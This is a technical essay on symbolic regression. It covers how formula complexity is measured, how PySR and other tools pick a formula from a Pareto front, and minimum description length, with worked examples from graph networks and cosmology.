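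Order of nonlinearity does little to help choose between a function and a close approximation of it, because two functions that behave alike should score alike on a measure of behaviour. Between 0 and 1, $\sin x$ and its Taylor polynomial $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$ both have order 5. The sine has only 2 nodes, while the polynomial has 15 even when factored as $x(1 + x^2(-\tfrac16 + \tfrac{1}{120}x^2))$, with $x^2$ written as $x \cdot x$. A preference for the sine therefore has to come from the notation or from outside knowledge.

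### How the operator set changes size

The sine has only 2 nodes because sine is in the operator set. Likewise, $\tan x$ has 2 nodes if the set contains the tangent. If the set contains only sine, cosine and division, the search has to use $\sin x/\cos x$, which has 5 nodes. SymTorch's default set has neither cosine nor division, so the shortest obvious form is $\sin(x)$ times the reciprocal of $\sin(x + 1.571)$, with 8 nodes.

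Powers have the same problem. With a power operator, $r^{-3}$ has 3 nodes: the operator, $r$ and $-3$. With only multiplication and inversion, it is written as the inverse of $r \times r \times r$ and has 6 nodes: one inversion, two multiplications and three copies of $r$.

This affects a result from Tan and colleagues, whose graph-network experiments had an inversion operator but no power operator. On their published front for one message in the $1/r^2$ simulation, the simplest formula with an inverse cube has a complexity of 12 and a loss of 0.0687. (The inverse-square law contains $r^3$ when written in coordinates.) With a power operator, the same formula would have had 9 nodes and would have displaced the formulas at complexities 9 and 10, which have losses of 0.0877 and 0.0843 and no inverse cube. The form of the physical law would therefore have appeared at a lower complexity, with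 the same network and queries.

Each extra operator also multiplies the number of formulas to search, so a larger operator set is not always better. A node count is hard to interpret without knowing which operators were allowed. Desmond notes that a straight line and a power law both have 5 nodes, but this is true only if the set includes powers. Description length also depends on the operator set, because the code for a tree grows with its node count.

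### Weights chosen by hand

If every node counts as 1, a sine is no more complex than a plus sign. Many researchers therefore set the weights of operators by hand, often without explaining the numbers. SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as 3 by default. Tan and colleagues also counted exponentials and logarithms as 3 in their graph-network experiments, but gave no reason for choosing 3. They allowed only a single variable or constant inside an exponential or logarithm, which limits nesting directly.

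Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, are open about how they chose theirs. They train a network whose connections are adjustable curves, then replace each curve with a function from a library. Every function in the library has a complexity $\Theta$, which is lowest for constants and straight lines and higher for functions such as $x\sin x$. One of their two selection rules picks the function with the lowest value of

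$$\text{mean squared error} \times 5^{\Theta},$$

so a function with one more unit of complexity wins only if it cuts the error more than fivefold. They say that they chose the values of $\Theta$ arbitrarily and tuned them during their experiments.

Small adjustments to such weights can change which formula a researcher sees. The table below rescores two formulas from the SymTorch demo. The first is the one with $x_0\sin(x_0)$. The second, $0.817x_0^2 + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.736$, is slightly more accurate and is written here without its redundant reciprocals.

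| Weight of a sine | Weight of a constant | $x_0\sin(x_0)$ formula | $x_0^2$ formula | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | Both |
| 3 | 2 | 17 | 17 | $x_0^2$ only |
| 4 | 2 | 19 | 18 | $x_0^2$ only |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 20 | Both |

The formula with $x_0\sin(x_0)$ is excluded when sines have a high weight and included again when constants do. The network gives no reason to prefer one row of this table over another. Researchers could instead learn from published formulas which combinations of operators are common. The weights would then be a function prior.

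In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) fit formulas to graph networks that predict properties of molecules and materials, and add linear corrections where the formulas fit poorly. They measure complexity by counting the coefficients and linear correction terms that remain after pruning, rather than nodes. For the energy released when molecules stick to metal surfaces, penalizing the corrections cut this count from 1,912 to 801 but raised the error from 0.23 to 0.27 electronvolts. For the band gap of a crystal, restricting the corrections to one part of the network cut the count from 397 to 304 but nearly doubled the error, from 0.0027 to 0.0049 electronvolts.

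This measure counts a coefficient as 1 whether it multiplies a single variable or a long expression. The result can differ sharply from other counts. For the energy of dissolving molecules in water, two versions of the method ended up with complexities of 219 and 220, although they had 3,159 and 389 trainable parameters before pruning.

### Whether shorter formulas are easier to read

People who use node count often justify it by saying that shorter formulas are easier to understand. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, observe that researchers usually measure interpretability by expression size, and call this a vague notion. They also argue that explanations meant for people need to be evaluated with people.

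Some evidence of this kind comes from an online survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020), which used randomly generated formulas. In some questions, people had to estimate a formula's output for given inputs or pick out its graph. For example, they had to estimate the value of $(5x_1 + 1)/\cos(x_2 - 3.14)$ at $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$, which is about −41. In other questions, they had to say how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays bounded. Every question had four possible answers, and people also rated their confidence.

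The survey drew 334 respondents, who gave 2,672 answers. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same features, dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, and were left with 73 data points. For each, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. They then fitted a linear formula for this readability score, in percent:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c.$$

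Here $\ell$ is the node count, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_f$ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sine), and $n_c$ is the number of times one such operation sits directly inside another.

Length lowers the score only slightly. Adding one more variable with a plus sign adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping an expression in a sine lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine goes directly inside or around another sine. On this fit, a sine counts as much as about nine ordinary nodes, well above SymTorch's weight of 3.

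The fit also separates the two formulas that have the same node count, giving $\sin(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ a score of 69.8 and $\sin(\sin(x_1 + x_2))$ a score of 65.3. The demo's formula with $x_0\sin(x_0)$ scores as more readable than the nested formula, at 67.1, even though it has more than twice as many nodes.

These coefficients are rough. The fit explains only about half of the variation, and longer formulas also have more operations, so the effects of length and number of operations are hard to separate. The survey formulas came from trees with a maximum depth of 4 and contained no exponentials or logarithms, so the survey does not directly support SymTorch's weights for those functions. It also tested whether people could work out what a formula does. Someone can do that without understanding why the formula has that form, which is often what a scientist wants to know.

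Virgolin and colleagues then ran a search using the readability score instead of node count. On three of their datasets, at a comparable point on the front, the formulas were about twice as long as those from a search that minimised node count, but had about half the readability penalty. They judged these formulas by inspection and did not run a second survey.

Readability also depends on the reader. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the ingredients for learning interpretable symbolic regression models*, examined a system that takes this into account by letting users steer the search with their own feedback. A case from Desmond shows how much recognition can matter. A search through every formula up to a certain size returned

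$$0.3989 \times 0.6065^{x^2},$$

which has 7 nodes. This is the standard normal curve, better known as $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The familiar form has at least one more node, but a statistician would recognise it at once.

### What the number is for

The best measure of complexity depends on why a simple formula is preferred, and readability is only one reason. If people will read the formula, the survey supports penalising functions such as sines, and especially nesting, more heavily than length.

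A second reason is generalisation, meaning accuracy on inputs not used for fitting. Vladislavleva and colleagues tested this on eight known equations and industrial measurements from a distillation tower. They fitted formulas on one region and tested them on inputs that extended slightly beyond it. On all nine problems, searches that minimised error and order of nonlinearity extrapolated better than searches that minimised error and the subtree sum. A short formula can still change sharply outside the fitted region, for example if it divides by something that reaches zero there. Alternating between the two measures from one generation of the search to the next gave formulas that were both compact and smooth.

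None of the eight known equations has extreme behavior in the test region, so a preference for smooth formulas was likely to help. This preference could hurt if the true function oscillates. In symbolic distillation, a smooth formula might also follow the true law beyond the training data but match the network poorly there.

A formula with more fitted constants can generalise worse, because the constants let it fit noise in the data. This matters more for a scientist with thirty measurements than for someone who can query a teacher network thousands of times.

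The third reason is the computation needed to evaluate the formula. At the Large Hadron Collider, a filter called the trigger has a few microseconds to accept or reject the data from a collision. Bollhalder, Canelli and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression*, took a network with 2.6 million parameters that scores how unusual a collision is, and distilled it into a single formula. They count the formula's operations after merging repeated subexpressions, because a circuit needs to compute each of those only once, whereas a node count would include every copy.

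They chose the size limit by measuring fidelity. They trained formulas at six sizes and checked how many of the ordinary collisions selected by the network each formula also selected. When the filter let through one ordinary collision in a thousand or in ten thousand, agreement stopped improving at about 500 operations. At one in a hundred thousand, it kept improving up to about 600. They therefore set the limit at 626 operations, the smallest of the six sizes at which agreement had levelled off for all three filter settings, and removed the least important terms step by step until the formula was below that limit.

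The final formula has 577 operations and uses 30 of the 57 available inputs. Few people would find it readable, but it runs in about 43 nanoseconds and takes up less than 1% of each type of resource on the chip. A small neural network distilled from the same teacher needs 3.9 times as many of the chip's basic logic units at the precision that preserves its performance.

Even for this purpose, an operation count is approximate. It counts a cosine and an addition as one operation each, but the chip looks up cosines in a table of 512 stored values. Bollhalder and colleagues also rounded the formula's coefficients to values that are easy to multiply by in binary. This cut the number of adders needed for those multiplications from 600 to 255 without changing the formula's form.

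## Picking one formula from the Pareto front

Of any two formulas on a Pareto front, one has the smaller error and the other is simpler. The front therefore does not rank the formulas, as Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*. To rank them, someone has to decide how much accuracy must improve to justify an extra unit of complexity.

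The choice of formula matters on a Pareto front that Tan and colleagues published for one of their graph networks. They trained the network on particles with an inverse-square force, and the formulas describe one component of the message from one particle to another. In the table, $m_2$ is the mass of the sending particle, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the separations in the two directions, and $r$ is the distance. The last column is PySR's selection score, defined below.

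| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $c/(r(r+\Delta x)) + 0.08$, with $c$ near zero | 0.0843 | 0.040 |
| 12 | $0.02\,\Delta x/r^3 + 0.08$ | 0.0687 | 0.102 |
| 14 | $0.01\,m_2\Delta x/r^3 + 0.08$ | 0.0513 | 0.146 |
| 16 | $0.01\,m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3 + 0.08$ | 0.0260 | 0.340 |
| 18 | $0.01\,m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\Delta y)/r^3 + 0.08$ | 0.0128 | 0.354 |
| 20 | $0.01(m_2 + 0.06)(\Delta x + 0.59\Delta y)/r^3 + 0.08$ | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

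The rest of the front consists of five simpler formulas, with losses from 0.0888 down to 0.0877. Two entries here differ from the printed original. The original omits the factor 0.01 at complexity 18, but the nodes only add up to 18 with a constant factor, and the row at complexity 20 has one. The original also has −0.01 at complexity 16, which would reverse the message relative to the surrounding rows, so the minus sign must be a misprint.

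### Error, size and the bend in the curve

The simplest rule is to take the formula with the lowest error, which here is the one at complexity 20. Error falls at every step along a front, so this rule always returns the longest formula on it. The result depends heavily on the maximum size the user allowed and how long the search ran. Here, the last two nodes add 0.06 to a mass, which lowers the loss by 2% but has no obvious physical meaning.

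The user can also fix the formula's size in advance. SymTorch lets the user choose a complexity and takes the formula from that row. On this front, a limit of 12 gives a formula with the right dependence on distance but no mass, 14 adds the mass, and 16 adds the second direction. A limit makes sense when formula size matters in practice, as on the collider's trigger chip, but which formulas fit within it depends on the hand-set operator weights.

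Many people look for the bend, the point where the curve of error against complexity stops falling steeply. Here the bend is clearly at complexity 18, because the loss drops by 0.0132 between complexities 16 and 18 and by only 0.0003 after that.

The SymTorch demo's front is less clear. On an ordinary plot, every formula from the linear one at complexity 9 onwards lies in the bottom 2% of the graph, so the curve looks flat. A logarithmic axis shows a nearly fivefold drop between complexities 12 and 17. Someone reading the first plot would probably report a formula without a sine, while someone reading the second would report one with two sines.

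A different kind of check uses a validation set, a batch of queries kept out of the fit. Desmond describes the usual procedure, which is to increase the complexity until the validation error becomes clearly worse than the error on the fitted data. This catches formulas that have fitted noise, but a teacher network normally returns the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no random noise. With thousands of queries, the two errors may stay close together all the way to the longest formula. The check is more useful if the validation queries come from the region where someone will use the formula.

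PySR users can choose a formula by their own criteria instead of its built-in rules. In the forum thread *How to select candidate equations using performance of test data more efficiently?* (2024), a user wanted to keep only the formulas whose error and correlation on test data met certain thresholds. Miles Cranmer, PySR's creator, replied with code that adds any measure the user chooses to the table of formulas.

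### PySR's score

PySR's score measures how quickly the logarithm of the loss falls. If $L_j$ is the loss of the $j$-th formula on the front and $C_j$ is its complexity, the score is

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(L_j/L_{j-1})}{C_j - C_{j-1}}.$$

Each formula's score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss from the next simpler formula on the front, divided by the complexity added. For the formula at complexity 16, the loss falls from 0.0513 to 0.0260. Its logarithm falls by 0.680, and dividing by the two added units of complexity gives a score of 0.340. For the formula at complexity 18, the loss falls from 0.0260 to 0.0128. Its logarithm falls by 0.709, again over two units, which gives a slightly higher score of 0.354.

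A small change in the complexity measure reverses this result. The formula at 18 has one more constant than the formula at 16. If each constant counted as 2, as in the SymTorch demo, the gap between them would grow from two units to three. The score of the formula at 18 would then drop to 0.236, and the formula at 16 would score highest, at an unchanged 0.340.

In both formulas, the message is proportional to $m_2$ and follows an inverse-square law. They differ in how they weight the force's two components. The formula of complexity 16 weights them equally, which is equivalent to measuring the force along an axis at 45° to the $x$ direction. In the formula of complexity 18, that axis is at about 31°.

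So the choice doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network learned an inverse-square law, but the formula at complexity 18 describes the network more accurately, with half the loss of the formula at 16. The 0.59 describes how this network happens to encode the force. A physicist who mistook the message for the force itself might prefer the formula at 16, because it treats the two directions alike, as the true law does.

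### The loss threshold

Tan and colleagues describe the score without a minimum standard of accuracy, but PySR's current documentation includes one. The default rule, "best", discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then picks the formula with the highest score from the rest. The "score" setting picks the formula with the highest score without applying a loss threshold, and "accuracy" picks the one with the lowest loss.

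On the front above, the lowest loss is 0.0125, so the cutoff is 0.0188. The formula with complexity 16 is excluded because its loss is 0.0260, about 2.1 times the lowest. Only the formulas with complexity 18 and 20 remain, and the one with 18 is the clear choice even if constants count as 2. Without the threshold, the choice would have been close.

It also uses an arbitrary number, which the documentation doesn't explain. Suppose the losses are mean squared errors, PySR's default, and someone replaces them with their square roots. Every score halves, so their order stays the same. But the loss at complexity 16 is now only 1.44 times the lowest, so that formula passes the threshold.

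The cutoff also depends on the most accurate formula on the front, usually one that nobody intends to use. Tan and colleagues allowed formulas up to complexity 25. If the search had found one of that size with a loss of 0.0080, the cutoff would have been 0.0120, which would have excluded every formula in the table. This is a particular risk in distillation, because the target is the network's exact output and the loss can keep falling as formulas get much longer. With noisy measurements, the noise limits how low the loss on new data can go.

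PySR can also compute scores from differences in loss instead of differences in log loss, an option described in its documentation for losses that can be negative. On the same table, this gives the formula at complexity 16 a score of 0.0127 and the formula at complexity 18 a score of 0.0066, so without the threshold, PySR would choose the formula at complexity 16.

### How neighbouring formulas affect the score

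The score compares each formula with the one before it on the front, so it depends on what else the search found. Suppose the search had also found a formula at complexity 15 with a loss of 0.040. This formula would score 0.249, too low to be picked. But the formula at complexity 16 would now be compared with it and would score $\ln(0.040/0.0260) = 0.431$, more than the 0.354 at complexity 18. Without a threshold, the pick would move from the formula at complexity 18 to the one at 16, though neither had changed. Any loss between about 0.037 and 0.051 at complexity 15 would have this effect.

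In the SymTorch demo, an accident of the search affected the score. The redundant reciprocals raised the complexity of the $x_0^2$ formula to 19, so its score measured only its small improvement over the formula with $x_0\sin(x_0)$ and came to about 0.06. At complexity 17, its score would have reflected the whole drop in loss from the next simpler formula.

A fixed penalty per unit of complexity avoids this problem. The user chooses a number $\lambda$ and picks the formula that minimises $\ln L + \lambda C$ over the whole front. Adding a poor formula then cannot change which of two others is better. On Tan and colleagues' front, the formula at complexity 18 is best for every $\lambda$ between 0.012 and 0.114. This range corresponds to requiring each extra node to reduce the loss by a fixed percentage between about 1.2% and 10.8%. Below that range the formula at 20 is best, and above it the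 constant is. The formula at 16 isn't best for any $\lambda$, even if constants count as 2. But the user still has to choose $\lambda$, whereas PySR's score doesn't require such a choice.

### Steep drops and adequate fit

A high score means that a formula is much better than the one before it, which may have been very bad. In an example in PySR's documentation, the best constant has a loss of 42.35. The next formula, $x_0^2$, has two more nodes, reduces the loss to 3.44 and scores 1.256, but still leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained. A formula with four more nodes than $x_0^2$ and a hundredth of its loss would score only 1.151 when compared directly with it. Without a threshold, PySR would pick $x_0^2$.

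The threshold prevents this mistake, but it is a relative standard. If every formula on the front fits badly, the best of them still passes, along with any others within 1.5 times its loss. Users therefore have to compare the loss itself with the variance of the network's outputs or with the error they can tolerate.

The opposite problem occurs when a simple formula already fits well. Halving a tiny loss earns as much as halving a large one, so the score can favour a correction that hardly matters. This may have happened when Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to Llama's arithmetic. As with addition, the score passed over the correct formula for multiplication and for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, though both were on their fronts. For multiplication, it picked

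$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin(x_0)}\right).$$

For 500 × 500, the extra fraction adds about 31 to 250,000, and its effect is similarly small for most three-digit numbers. At $x_0 = 223$, however, the denominator is almost zero and the fraction is enormous. Tan and colleagues attribute the fraction to systematic errors, but the position of this spike suggests that the search may have used it to fit one or a few badly wrong answers involving 223. Checking the model's answers for that number would show which explanation is right.

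### Choosing by the formula's later use

Someone who knows what the formula is for can try each candidate on that task. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) did this for safety testing in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. They wanted to find inputs that make a machine violate its specification, without running the real machine many times. Their test system was a simulated magnet floating above a coil. They trained a small network on recorded runs to predict the system's rate of change at each moment, then fitted formulas to the network's outputs using the Julia library behind PySR.

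The formula that best matched the rates of change had complexity 30. But the task was to predict whole trajectories, so Kötz and colleagues also simulated each candidate from the starting point of a recorded run and compared the result with the recording. A formula of complexity 23 did better on this test than the one of complexity 30. They therefore selected the candidate with the lowest trajectory error. They also discarded formulas that ignored the control input or became unstable in simulation, because neither kind would help find dangerous inputs.

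The two tests can disagree because errors in a rate of change accumulate over time. If one formula's rate is always too high by 0.01, the predicted position is off by 0.2 after 20 seconds. Suppose another formula's rate is off by $0.05\sin(10t)$. Its mean squared error in the rate is about 12 times larger, but the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so the position is never off by more than 0.01.

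This is one comparison on one system, and it used the runs that had trained the network, so it does not show that the shorter formula predicts new runs better. It also measures agreement with the machine rather than with the network, so a formula could score well by correcting the network's mistakes. That would be useful in safety testing but would make the formula a worse description of the network.

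The results were similarly mixed for the Lorenz equations that Tan and colleagues distilled. The equations predicted trajectories from new starting points better than the network did, but on later data from the trajectory used in training, their error in the rates of change was 15.65, compared with 8.18 for the network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted its single training trajectory, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

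Other uses depend on a formula's slopes. In *The Degeneracy Distillery*, Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) study scientific models in which different parameters have similar effects on the data. In a simple heater, for example, raising the voltage has the same effect as raising the current, because only their product matters. They train networks to convert the original parameters into new coordinates whose effects on the data are separate and about equally strong. They then search for a formula for each coordinate.

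Makinen and colleagues pick a formula from the front using a version of description length, which penalises poor fit, a complicated form, a large number of constants, and constants that need fine tuning. For comparison, they also select by "flatness", which they measure by replacing the network's slopes with those of a candidate formula and checking how well the new coordinates still separate the parameters' effects. The flatness rule ignores length, and they report that it usually produced better-separated coordinates, which is unsurprising because it measures that separation.

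A formula can match a network's outputs closely and still have the wrong slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a formula changes its output by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 1. Such an error would do little harm in a simulation like the one by Kötz and colleagues, where fast oscillations tend to cancel out, but it could ruin a change of coordinates.

Makinen and colleagues also have a natural standard for whether a formula fits well enough. They train several networks for the same coordinates and measure a formula's error relative to the spread among those networks. If the error is smaller than the spread, a longer formula would mostly fit details that differ between the networks. PySR's score has no such reference point, although anyone who can train several teacher networks could add one.

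### Who should set the trade-off

The usual ways of picking a formula from a Pareto front include judging by eye, fixing a size, using a test set and combining accuracy with complexity in a score. Desmond objects that these have "no rigorous justification", even though they can radically change the result. Desmond compares PySR's score to inventing a trade-off between fit and the number of parameters while ignoring Bayesian evidence, where the trade-off follows from probability theory. Desmond's alternative is description length, which measures both fit and complexity in nats and so gives a single ranking.

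The inverse-square example supports this criticism of the score. Without the threshold, the top-scoring formula changes if each constant counts as 2 toward complexity, if the score uses plain differences, or if the search finds one more mediocre formula, even though the network stays the same.

One reply is that the right trade-off depends partly on what the user needs, which cannot be determined from the data. Tan and colleagues point out that Newton's $F = ma$ leaves out drag and relativity on purpose, because including them would make the law harder to understand for very little gain in accuracy. Similarly, an engineer with a fixed amount of space on a chip has a good reason to limit the formula's size, as Kötz and colleagues do to care about trajectories. Other people can examine these reasons and test whether the chosen formula meets the need.

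This reply justifies using a size limit, an error tolerance or a test on the intended task. It is a much weaker justification for PySR's score, because hardly anyone needs the steepest fall in log loss per node for its own sake. The score is better for identifying promising formulas than for making the final choice.

A formula chosen to suit a user's purpose is weak evidence about the network, since two users with different needs can reasonably pick different formulas from the same front. The user should state the purpose before looking at the front. Otherwise, someone who expects a symmetrical force law could choose the formula at complexity 16 because it fits that expectation, and afterwards say they chose it for its simplicity.

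## Description length

Minimum description length treats the choice between formulas as a data compression problem. Suppose a sender wants to pass a list of measured outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a formula that approximates the outputs, followed by the corrections, instead of sending every output in full. A more complicated formula takes longer to transmit but leaves smaller errors to correct. The best formula is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

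The unit of length is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The formula and the errors share this unit, so their lengths can simply be added. The version that Desmond recommends comes from Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*. It writes the total as

$$L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the formula and $L(D|H)$ is the length of the errors it leaves.

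### The errors and the tree

An efficient code uses short codewords for likely values and long ones for unlikely values. A value with probability $p$ takes $-\ln p$ nats, so one with a probability of 1/8 takes 2.08 nats, or three bits. The errors therefore cost $-\ln\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data if the formula is right and the measurements scatter around it. For $N$ measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

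$$-\ln\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(y_i - f(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{N}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

An output that differs from the formula's value by $\sigma$ takes half a nat more to encode than one that matches it exactly, and a difference of $3\sigma$ takes 4.5 nats more. If $\sigma$ were ten times smaller, the same differences would add a hundred times as many nats. The noise level $\sigma$ therefore determines how much a more accurate formula shortens the encoding of the outputs.

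The sender encodes the expression tree by listing its nodes from the top down. The straight line $\theta_0 + \theta_1x$ becomes $+, \theta, \times, \theta, x$. The receiver can rebuild the tree from this list because each operator takes a known number of arguments. If the tree has $k$ nodes and uses $n$ different symbols, there are $n^k$ possible lists, so specifying one takes $k\ln n$ nats. The line has five nodes and four symbols, which gives $5\ln 4 = 6.93$ nats.

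This is a slight simplification. Bartlett and colleagues note that the sender would also have to tell the receiver which symbols are in use, and that a more efficient code would give common operators shorter codewords.

### The precision of a constant

A fitted constant can have infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round it. If the sender rounds $\theta$ to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$, stating which multiple takes $\ln(|\theta|/\Delta)$ nats, and the sign takes another $\ln 2$. A larger $\Delta$ shortens this part of the message, but it moves the constant away from its best value, so the errors take more nats to encode.

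How much a constant adds to the description length depends on the Fisher information $I$, the curvature of $-\ln\mathcal{L}$ at the constant's best value. A small $I$ means that many other values would fit almost as well (Reuter and de Franca, *Are you sure?*, 2026). For the formula $\theta x$ with Gaussian noise, $I = \sum x_i^2/\sigma^2$, so more data or less noise increases $I$. When a formula has only one constant, $1/\sqrt I$ is that constant's standard error.

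The best $\Delta$ follows in three steps.

1. Rounding shifts the constant by some amount $d$ between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, with every value equally likely. Near the best value, this raises the cost of the errors by $\tfrac12 Id^2$.
2. The average of $d^2$ over that interval is $\Delta^2/12$, so the average rise is $I\Delta^2/24$.
3. The parts of the message that depend on $\Delta$ are therefore $I\Delta^2/24 - \ln\Delta$. The derivative is zero when $I\Delta/12 = 1/\Delta$, which gives

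$$\Delta = \sqrt{12/I}.$$

This is about 3.5 standard errors. The typical rounding error (the square root of the average $d^2$) is then exactly one standard error, so rounding adds about as much uncertainty as the data had already left.

Putting this $\Delta$ into the cost of the constant gives

$$\ln 2 + \ln|\theta| - \tfrac12\ln 12 + \tfrac12\ln I = \ln|\theta| + \tfrac12\ln I - \tfrac12\ln 3,$$

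because $\tfrac12\ln 12$ is $\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln 3$. The $\ln 2$ for the sign cancels, and $-\tfrac12\ln 3$ is left over for each constant.

### The full formula

For a formula with $p$ constants, Bartlett and colleagues add everything up to

$$L(D) = -\ln\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + k\ln n - \frac p2\ln 3 + \sum_j\ln c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\frac12\ln I_{ii} + \ln|\hat\theta_i|\right).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the best-fitting constants. The $c_j$ are whole numbers that appear when a formula is simplified, such as the 2 when $x + x$ becomes $2x$. If a constant is smaller than its rounding step, it is set to zero and the likelihood is recalculated without it.

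The formula uses the likelihood at the unrounded constants, so it leaves out the length that rounding adds to the message, which averages half a nat per constant at the best $\Delta$. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) gives a version that includes it. That version also rounds all the constants jointly, which shortens the message when a change in one constant can make up for a change in another.

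### The expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues tested the formula on the rate at which the universe expands. Their program generates every formula up to a maximum size, so the result cannot depend on what a random search finds. With eight symbols and at most ten nodes, there were 5.2 million valid trees. Removing duplicates left 134,234 formulas, of which 119,861 had constants to fit.

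The target was $H^2$, the square of the expansion rate, as a function of $x = 1 + z$. The redshift $z$ measures how much the expansion has stretched light on its way to us, so light with a higher redshift left its source earlier. In the standard model of cosmology, $H^2$ follows the Friedmann equation, which here is $\theta_0 + \theta_1x^3$. The first term comes from dark energy and the second from matter.

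One dataset had 32 "cosmic chronometers", which are estimates of $H$ from the ages of old galaxies, and the other had 1,590 supernovae, whose brightness shows their distance. The table compares the Friedmann equation with the shortest description of each dataset, in nats.

| | $\theta_0x^2$, chronometers | Friedmann, chronometers | $\theta_0x^x$, supernovae | Friedmann, supernovae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
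| Errors | 8.36 | 7.28 | 706.18 | 701.85 |
| Tree | 5.49 | 12.48 | 6.93 | 12.48 |
| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 | 5.11 | 8.81 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 | 718.22 | 723.13 |

Written as $\theta_0 \times x \times x$, the first formula has five nodes and three symbols, so its tree cost is $5\ln 3 = 5.49$. The Friedmann equation has nine nodes and four symbols when $x^3$ is written as a product of three $x$s, so its tree cost is $9\ln 4 = 12.48$.

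The constant in $\theta_0x^2$ is 3,883, in the usual units, and takes 2.53 nats to encode. That code length implies a standard error of about 180 and hence a rounding step of about 620. The constant is then 6.3 steps from zero, and $\ln 6.3 + \ln 2 \approx 2.53$.

The Friedmann equation fits both datasets better, but not by enough to offset its extra length. Its total description length is 7.12 nats greater on the chronometers and 4.91 nats greater on the supernovae. In the full rankings, 38 formulas place above it on the first dataset and 36 on the second.

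Bartlett and colleagues do not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong, partly because the rival formulas give similar expansion rates where most of the data lie. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy, which is close to the measured share, the Friedmann equation makes the squared expansion rate proportional to $1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac13z^3$, while the series for $x^x$ begins $1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac12z^3$. With the fitted constants, the two expansion rates differ by 1.3% at a redshift of 0.5. At a redshift of 2, where there are few supernovae, $x^x$ gives a rate 67% higher.

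The formula $x^2$ expands to $(1+z)^2 = 1 + 2z + z^2$, which doesn't match the Friedmann equation to second order, although Desmond writes that this formula matches too. It does well on the chronometers because their errors are large. The two fitted curves differ by at most about 10% between redshifts 0 and 2, and the average measurement is uncertain by about 20%.

The second reason comes from a simulation in which Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial chronometer data from the Friedmann equation and ranked the formulas again. With errors of 20%, they needed about a thousand measurements before the Friedmann equation ranked first, but ten were enough with errors of 5%. So even if the equation is exactly right, we would not expect it to rank first with 32 measurements of the current quality.

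Mouta, Sousa-Neto and Alcaniz (2026), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?*, did a narrower search with more data. They assumed the usual term for matter and searched only for a formula for the density of dark energy over time. Using supernovae, the clustering of galaxies and a constraint from the cosmic microwave background, they found that a constant density, as in the standard model, has the shortest description. Several formulas with a changing density also fit the observations acceptably.

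In all of these cases, the researchers fitted formulas to observations with known measurement errors. No neural network was involved.

### An earlier code with fixed precision

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, had already measured formulas in bits. They too charged $k\log_2 n$ for the symbols, but they coded numbers differently. An integer $m$ costs $\log_2(1+|m|)$ bits, and a real number $r$ costs

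$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1 + (r/\epsilon)^2\right), \qquad \epsilon = 2^{-30}.$$

The formula for kinetic energy, $m \times v \times v/2$, uses four distinct symbols a total of six times, plus the integer 2. Its description length is therefore $6\log_2 4 + \log_2 3$, or about 13.6 bits.

The value of $\epsilon$ is about one billionth, so every real constant is stored to roughly nine decimal places, whether or not the data justify that precision. The constant 3,883 from the chronometer formula would take 42 bits, compared with 2.53 nats (less than 4 bits) in the later code. Bartlett and colleagues object that the fixed precision is arbitrary and heavily penalises real numbers compared with integers and fractions. This is less of a problem for textbook equations, whose constants are often whole numbers, and AI Feynman 2.0 also tries rounding each fitted constant to a nearby integer or fraction.

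Udrescu and colleagues encode the errors the same way as the constants and average the code length over the data points. Large errors count for much less than they do in a mean squared error, so a few bad points do not distort the fit. The researchers plot accuracy against complexity and keep the whole Pareto front instead of adding the two lengths together.

### When the data come from a network

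The error term in Bartlett and colleagues' formula needs a noise level, but a teacher network's outputs have no noise. For a benchmark of 100,000 exact points, Bartlett and colleagues ranked the formulas by mean squared error instead, since "without uncertainties there is no likelihood". For the benchmarks in their 2023 paper, they added noise with a standard deviation half that of the outputs. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026) recommends description length for ranking many candidates quickly, but its tests all used data with one level of added noise. Results like these do not directly show how description length behaves on exact outputs.

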